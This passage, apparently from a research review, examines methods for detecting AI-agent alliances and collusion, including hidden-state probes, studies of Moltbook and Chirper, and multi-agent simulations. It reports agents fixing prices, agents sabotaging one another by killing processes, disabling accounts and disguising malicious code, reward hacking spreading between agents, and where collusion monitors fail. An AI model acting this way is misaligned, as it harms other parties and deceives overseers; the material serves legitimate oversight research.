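| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 1.0 | 1.0/1.2 + 1.0/1.2 = 1.67 |

Trying every division takes too long in a large group, so Berg and colleagues use a faster spectral method. They put the weights in a matrix M and each agent's total weight in a diagonal matrix D, and calculate L = I − D^(−1/2) M D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix. The eigenvector for the second-smallest eigenvalue of L has one number for each agent. Agents with negative numbers go in one group and the rest in the other. In the example, that eigenvector is proportional to (1, 1, −1, −1), which gives the best division. Repeating the procedure inside each group finds smaller groups.

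The method always splits the agents into groups, even when no real groups exist. To check whether the split is meaningful, an observer can divide the average weight within groups by the average weight between them. A ratio near 1 means the split is probably arbitrary, and the ratio in the example is 4.

### Results with trained agents

Berg and colleagues first tested the method on twelve small networks that learned by trial and error. The agents formed three groups of four, each made up of two pairs. Each agent earned rewards for choosing the same action as its group and a bonus for matching its partner. In four of five runs, the first cut separated one whole group from the other two, and in the fifth it misplaced one agent. Further cuts found all six pairs in every run.

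In another test, two agents swapped groups partway through training. Rewards dipped and then recovered, so the swap could not be detected from later rewards, but the method found the new groups in all five runs.

The researchers also tested agents that behaved alike without being connected. They trained twelve networks separately, each to copy one of three fixed rules. Networks that copied the same rule agreed 98.4% of the time, and two standard methods for grouping by behaviour sorted them into three perfect coalitions. When each network received its own random inputs, the hidden states showed no such groups, with a ratio of 1.01. But when all the networks received the same inputs, the three false groups also appeared in the hidden states.

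That last result affects how we should interpret the successes. In the reward game, members of a group received a common signal, and partners received another. Each agent's only other input was a label identifying it, so any dependence between two agents' recorded hidden states must have come from the signals they shared. The method correctly found which agents were receiving the same information, and in this game those agents were also on the same team. Language-model agents in one chat all read the same messages whether or not they are allies, so they can easily share information without being on the same team.

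### Results with names in a prompt

The language-model test used one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, rather than separate agents. Berg and colleagues gave it short descriptions of four people called Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, recorded its hidden state at each name, and treated the four names as if they were agents. Each of the five runs used 200 differently worded descriptions, and the researchers shuffled the names so that the order of mention couldn't produce the result.

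The method found the two teams in all five runs when the text described them, but its division matched the two-team pattern only once when the text described one united team. It also tracked a change of teams described in the text, and it worked when the text never mentioned teams and only described who passed reports to whom. However, the differences in weight were small, with a ratio only slightly above 1 for the two described teams (the paper gives both 1.09 and 1.16).

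The most useful test for an observer checked whether the method followed team labels or behavior when the two conflicted. The text put Alice and Bob on one team and Carol and Dave on the other, but described Alice working closely with Carol while Bob and Dave worked alone. The method followed the labels in all five runs. It grouped Alice with Carol only when the researchers removed the labels. Someone looking for undeclared coalitions needs a method that detects Alice and Carol's cooperation even when the text puts them on different teams.

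The test shows that a model's hidden states reflect the relationships it reads about. Berg and colleagues leave to future work whether the method would find an alliance between agents that are writing to each other.

Even with real agents, the method couldn't give ties the positive or negative signs that balance theory requires. Mutual information is never negative, so it measures only how strong a tie is. The hidden states of two rivals that watch each other closely could depend heavily on each other, just as those of two allies could, and the method might put the rivals in the same group.

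### What internal states add to a transcript

Agents can coordinate through messages that look ordinary to a reader. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents' internal states reveal coordination that isn't visible in their transcripts. Its benchmark, NARCBench, uses groups of four agents. In some runs, two of the agents have instructions to collude, and in the others none do.

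The researchers used data from committee discussions in which the colluders steered a vote to train a probe, a simple classifier that gives each agent a suspicion score based on its internal state. They then combined the four agents' scores into one score for the whole run. One way is to take the highest score, and another is to subtract the average of the two lowest from the average of the two highest.

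They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On six new kinds of task, such as code review and news writing, the best way of combining scores reached 0.72 to 0.93, depending on the model. On another test, where the public messages looked ordinary, it reached 0.99 or 1.00 for all four models. Claude Sonnet, reading only the transcripts of that test, caught 11 of 20 collusive runs even after seeing examples from the committee discussions.

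Those are the best results for each model, and no single method was best everywhere. For GPT-OSS-20B on the test with ordinary-looking messages, one method scored 0.99 and another 0.40, which is worse than guessing. An observer would have to choose a method before knowing which one works.

The results on the six new tasks are also weaker when false alarms must be rare. With a threshold that flagged 1% of honest runs, the best method for Llama-3.1-70B caught 38% of collusive ones. If one run in a hundred involved collusion, this probe would correctly flag 38 of every 10,000 runs and wrongly flag 99, so nearly three in four alarms would be false.

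Larger groups make small coalitions harder to detect. Qwen3-32B's best score on the new tasks fell from 0.88 with two colluders among four agents to 0.64 with two among eight. Rose and colleagues kept only the collusive runs in which both colluders coordinated and carried out the plan, so the results don't show how well a probe detects a coalition that fails.

The probes also performed poorly when nobody had told the agents to collude. In a task like Cahyono's, two agents had to judge work that they couldn't fully see. At least one of them accepted the work anyway in 229 of 480 rounds, but an agent explicitly mentioned the coordination in only two of those. Someone reading the transcripts would have had almost no evidence of collusion, and the probes didn't do much better. The best of the five methods scored 0.73, and three scored close to 0.5. Rose and colleagues add that some of these agents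 may have shown poor judgement rather than colluded, in which case there was no coalition for the probe to detect.

The method tests whether some subgroup is colluding and gives each agent one score, so a suspicious result doesn't identify who is allied with whom. If two rival pairs in the same group were both colluding, all four agents might score highly, and an observer couldn't tell from the scores which agents were paired. The observer could use the warning to decide which conversations to examine, but would still need messages or actions to work out the ties. The method also requires access to every agent's internal state, which the system's operator may have but an outsider usually doesn't.

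### Random and systematic causes of mismatch

The signs agents express in messages can differ from their stances, and the resulting errors can be random or systematic. Reading more messages reduces random errors, such as those caused by an ambiguous sentence, but not systematic ones, which recur in the same direction.

Suppose a reader misreads the tone of each message 20% of the time, at random. If an agent's messages match its attitude toward another agent, taking the majority reading of nine messages cuts the error rate to about 2%. But if the agent is hostile and always writes warmly, reading the tone correctly gives the wrong answer. The reader then mistakes the hostile tie for a friendly one 80% of the time from one message and 98% of the time from nine, and becomes more confident in the mistake as it reads more messages.

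Four common causes of mismatch are all mainly systematic, though they affect different ties.

| Cause | Typical error | Which ties it affects | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Hostile ties look friendly | All the ties of a polite model | Compare how the agent writes to different partners |
| Role instructions | A critic looks hostile, or a conciliator friendly | The ties of the agent with that role | Run the agents again with different roles |
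| Conformity | Dissenters look like part of the majority | Ties between dissenters and the majority | Ask for private answers before and after the discussion |
| Strategic deception | A tie looks the way the deceiver wants | The ties that matter to its plan | Compare messages with later actions |

Uniform politeness is the easiest to allow for. An observer can treat an agent's usual warmth as neutral and look for partners it treats more coolly. This fails if its messages are equally warm to everyone.

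Role instructions can make agents' public messages differ from their private beliefs. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), the prompt gave 80% of the agents a private belief, told them that the group thought otherwise, and set them the goal "Share your thoughts while fitting in." Between 55% and 65% conformed, whether the group had 10 agents or 40. Adding agents didn't reduce conformity because each new dissenter received the same instruction.

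Conformity is partly random, since the same agent may give in on one question and hold out on another. But the errors all favour the majority, and they can also follow group lines. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that agents resist a wrong majority more when its members belong to another group, because they give outsiders less weight and not because they check the facts more carefully. Public answers could therefore split into neat camps along declared group lines even when private answers don't.

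**Strategic deception** is the hardest to correct because the deceiver chooses which signs to falsify. A deceiver can change several signs at once and keep them consistent, so checking the triads doesn't reveal the deception, as in the earlier example of an agent that misstates all its ties. If it suspects that someone is reading its private answers, it can falsify those too.

An agent that publicly backs its sponsor's candidate may be following its role, giving way to pressure or planning to ask for a favour. Its confidential reply may reveal that it disagrees about the candidate, but an observer would have to change the role or the pressure and rerun the debate to find out which one made the difference.

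## Networks of AI agents observed online

Thousands of AI agents write to one another on a few public websites, where researchers don't choose the agents, the task or who can write to whom, as they do in experiments. Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a forum much like Reddit, where agents post in topic communities, comment and vote while people mostly watch. Chirper, an older site, resembles X, and its agents can also follow one another. Researchers have mapped who answers or follows whom on both sites, but these maps don't show which agents are allies or rivals.

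### How Moltbook's agents are connected

Researchers usually draw a one-way tie from each commenter to the agent it answers. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, found 161,320 such ties among 17,417 agents within a week of Moltbook's opening. That is roughly the number expected for a group of that size, based on the trend in human networks.

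Few of the ties between agents ran both ways. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found that 19.7% were mutual in the first three and a half days. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 6.7 million comments over 40 days and put the share at 3.3%. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) gives 12.9%. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, found only about 1%, but their data left out replies to other comments.

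The human figures these papers cite range from 22% to 70%. The comparison is rough because the 22% comes from Twitter follows, and a follow lasts longer than a single reply. Still, 93.5% of the comments in Holtz's data received no reply. On the human websites that Leskovec and colleagues studied, balance theory worked better when users rated each other, so the theory may be of little use for most ties on Moltbook.

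Estimates of clustering, the tendency of an agent's contacts to be in contact with each other, depend on the method of averaging. Holtz calculated the share of each agent's pairs of contacts that had a tie, and these shares averaged 0.470. Pooling all such pairs across the network gave only 0.043. An agent with two connected contacts scores 1, while a hub with thousands of mostly unconnected contacts scores close to 0. The first method gives both agents equal weight, but in the second the hub counts for more because it has far more pairs of contacts.

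Hou and Ji report that their network of AI agents was more clustered than nearly all the human networks they compared it with, and more clustered than a null model that kept each agent's number of ties. Yet nearly every kind of connected triad was rarer than in the null model. These results may conflict because Hou and Ji measured clustering in the whole network but counted triads in a sample of 5,000 agents.

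Replies and posts were very unevenly distributed. In Hou and Ji's data, the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all replies. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that a single community held 63.4% of posts. On a scale from 0 (all communities have the same number of posts) to 1 (one community has them all), Moltbook scored 0.986 and Reddit about 0.85.

### Why a triangle of replies is not a triangle of alliances

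Someone has to read a reply to assign it a positive or negative sign. Suppose agent B thanks agent A for a post, agent C calls the same post a scam, and C asks B a question. The three agents form a triangle in the reply network, as they would if C had praised A. A signed network would have a positive tie between A and B, a negative tie between A and C, and perhaps a neutral tie between B and C.

Very active agents also create triangles just by commenting widely. One account in the data from Price and colleagues commented on posts by 3,473 agents. Any tie between two of those agents completes a triangle with that account, whatever the three wrote.

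Popular communities have a similar effect. Price and colleagues built a second network in which two agents had a tie if both had posted in the same community. It had about 32 million ties among 10,191 agents, mostly because so many had posted in one general community. Under this rule, a community with 1,000 posters produces 499,500 ties and about 166 million triangles, even if no agent reads another's post.

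The researchers reduced this effect by giving more weight to small communities. Among the 100 best-connected agents, they then found a tight group of 14 accounts promoting the cryptocurrency Nano, with names such as XNO_Scout. These accounts probably share an aim, but the evidence for that is their names, since the network shows only that they posted in the same places.

The site's operator also shapes the ties between agents. Moltbook's agents fetch a list of instructions from the site every half hour, and Zerhoudi and colleagues quote its advice to "be the friend who shows up." A friendly comment may therefore reflect the instructions and reveal little about the agent's attitude to the recipient. When the site limited new agents' activity on 8 February, their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. An observer who didn't know about the rule might think that newcomers had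 lost interest in other agents.

Human owners can direct what their agents post, and some accounts may not belong to agents at all. Price and colleagues cite reports of a security flaw that suggested weak or absent checks on whether a person or an agent was operating an account. A group of agents that support one another could also have a single owner. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that organised groups of accounts are not a problem, because 99.99% of the X accounts linked to Moltbook had only one agent. But one person can open many X accounts, and 71.1% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no description.

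### Reading signs into the replies

Votes on Wikipedia showed whether ties were positive or negative without any reading of text. The same method doesn't work on Moltbook, which publishes only vote totals, so an observer can't tell which agent voted for which. Downvotes are also extremely rare. Zerhoudi and colleagues found only 1,084 on 6.7 million comments.

They also used a program trained on human debates to classify how comments related to earlier messages. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) instead classified the tone of about 1.5 million comments from a longer period.

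| What the program classified | Friendly-looking | Neither | Hostile-looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 34.18% support | 65.81% unrelated or rephrased | 0.01% conflict |
| Tone | 26.6% positive | 53.8% neutral | 19.6% negative |

The hostile-looking share is almost 2,000 times as large in the second row. Neither figure measures rivalry, because a reply can be negative in tone but sympathetic, as when one agent complains about a slow computer and another says that it hates slow computers too. Ben chaabane and colleagues found that 29.67% of replies to negative messages were also negative, and some of those may have been agreement. Their tone classifier matched 84% of the labels on 300 messages checked by hand. The other three classifiers they tried matched between 39% and 62%, so the choice of classifier alone could change many signs.

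The argument classifier may miss ways of disagreeing that are common among AI agents but rare in human debates. If an observer treated support as a plus and conflict as a minus, there would be about 3,400 pluses for every minus. About 99.9% of triads would then be balanced by chance, so even a nearly perfect balance score would not be evidence of alliances.

No published study appears to have labeled pairs of agents on Moltbook or Chirper as friendly or hostile and then tested the triads for balance. *Keep Your Friends Close, and Your Enemies Closer* (2024) describes such a test for people on Twitter, with random signs as the null model. Using the test to check the paper's predicted signs is reasonable only because earlier research had found weak balance in human networks. No one has shown this for AI agents, so a poor match with balance theory on Moltbook could mean that the predicted signs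 were wrong or that the agents' relations were not balanced.

### Toxic language and following on Chirper

Chirper's agents start with a short personality description and keep a memory of their past actions. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 agents between April 2023 and May 2024. About 42.8% of follows were mutual, similar to the rate in human networks.

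About 31% of the agents had written at least one toxic post. The researchers measured whether these agents tended to follow one another, using a scale on which 0 means no preference and 1 means that agents follow only their own kind. Chirper scored 0.064, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 for two human networks. When the researchers compared agents that had at least four toxic posts with agents that had none, the score was 0.100, compared with 0.200 and 0.228 for the human networks.

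Toxic agents therefore seem to form less of a separate group than toxic people do. But another measure in the same paper makes it unclear whether toxic agents preferred one another at all. With the four-post threshold, follows between toxic and non-toxic agents were 1.66 times as common as expected, whereas a preference for similar agents should make them rarer.

The evidence that agents follow others with similar interests is more consistent. When an agent followed another, its posts were on average 1.91 times as similar to that agent's posts as to other agents' posts. Connected agents also became more alike over the next year, as we would expect if they influenced one another.

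The paper doesn't test balance theory. An appendix mentions that triangles are related to the theory, then measures clustering among follows, which have no negative sign. Toxic language doesn't show which agents were hostile to each other, because it describes an agent's posts in general. Hostility to humans was a major theme of the toxic posts, so two agents that both wrote such posts might have been allies. Chirper lets agents dislike a post or unfollow another agent, and these actions would be a better starting point for a signed network.

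### Collusion and sabotage in simulated groups

Experiments with larger groups show what real alliances and rivalries might look like. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which three to eight agents with identical costs competed to sell goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and anyone reading the channel would have found the alliance easily. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had agreed on minimum prices.

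Even without a direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers with equal costs that compete fiercely should also end up charging the same price, close to cost. Prices that stay well above cost would be better evidence. Agents running on the same model can also make identical choices without any agreement. In an early version of another experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

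In a third experiment, three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to shut down one another's processes and disable accounts. Some disguised their malicious code as another agent's. An observer who trusted the record of attacks would mark the wrong tie as negative, so actions, like messages, can mislead.

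These conflicts began with three mutual enemies, a case in which strict balance predicts that two will team up against the third. Anthropic classified the endings as force, passivity, a truce among all three, or no settlement, with no separate category for an alliance of two. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. A truce can produce a balanced triad of three friendly ties, but the agents may only have realised that their instructions clashed. Temporary alliances could also have formed before the end, so the experiment isn't a clear test of balance.

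A lack of conflict can be equally hard to interpret. When Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game, older models often made clashing code changes that they then abandoned. Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, avoided most clashes by keeping to their own files. An observer might infer hostility among the older models and friendship among the newer ones, but the main difference was how often the agents worked on the same thing.

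### Cheating that spreads without a pact

Agents can also come to behave alike by copying their neighbours. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. One experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent saw the code that its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others always submitted honest work.

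The share of agents that cheated on the first of two problems rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents posted no warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Cheating also depended on the problem, since only the planted agents cheated on the second one.

An observer would see neighbouring agents break the same rule and might suspect a conspiracy. But a cheating agent got only its own work past the test, which did nothing for its neighbours. Several smaller experiments also suggest that the agents were copying a method and had no special tie to its author:

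- A chat message from the cheater recommending the cheat had no effect. With the message, 53 of 84 agents cheated, and without it 54 did.
- Agents working alone cheated more after seeing an anonymous example of the cheat. Attributing the example to a teammate made no further difference.
- Official approval had a large effect. When the record showed that the system had accepted a cheat, 96% of agents copied it, but only 68% did if an added line said that an audit had reversed the decision.

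Models also differed in how readily they copied cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat that had been accepted, while some OpenAI models nearly always copied the cheat. A network that mixed these models could split into cheaters and rule-followers, which would look like two camps even if there were no friendship within each group or hostility between them.

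Triangles wouldn't help to separate imitation from alliance here, because some of Vaid's networks contain them by design. He arranged the agents on a grid so that many of an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of each other, which created 512 triangles before any agent submitted code. Hidden states might not help either, because agents that read the same code can share information without being allies.

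### Checking inferred groups on a live site

Live sites provide far more data than these experiments, including data on behaviour that no researcher planned. For example, Holtz found that 34.1% of early messages on Moltbook were exact duplicates, and that seven texts accounted for 16.1% of all messages. This repetition could make unrelated accounts look coordinated.

The sites don't record which agents are truly allied. Price and colleagues divided Moltbook's agents into 79 groups based on shared communities and 56 based on comments, but nothing on the site shows which of these groups, if any, were alliances. Many relationships may also be too short to study. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments were inactive for at least the last two days of the 40-day dataset.

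Researchers could partly test a method for detecting alliances by adding their own agents to a site and secretly telling some of them to help one another. A method that missed this small coalition would probably miss others like it, but finding it wouldn't show that the other groups the method reported were real.
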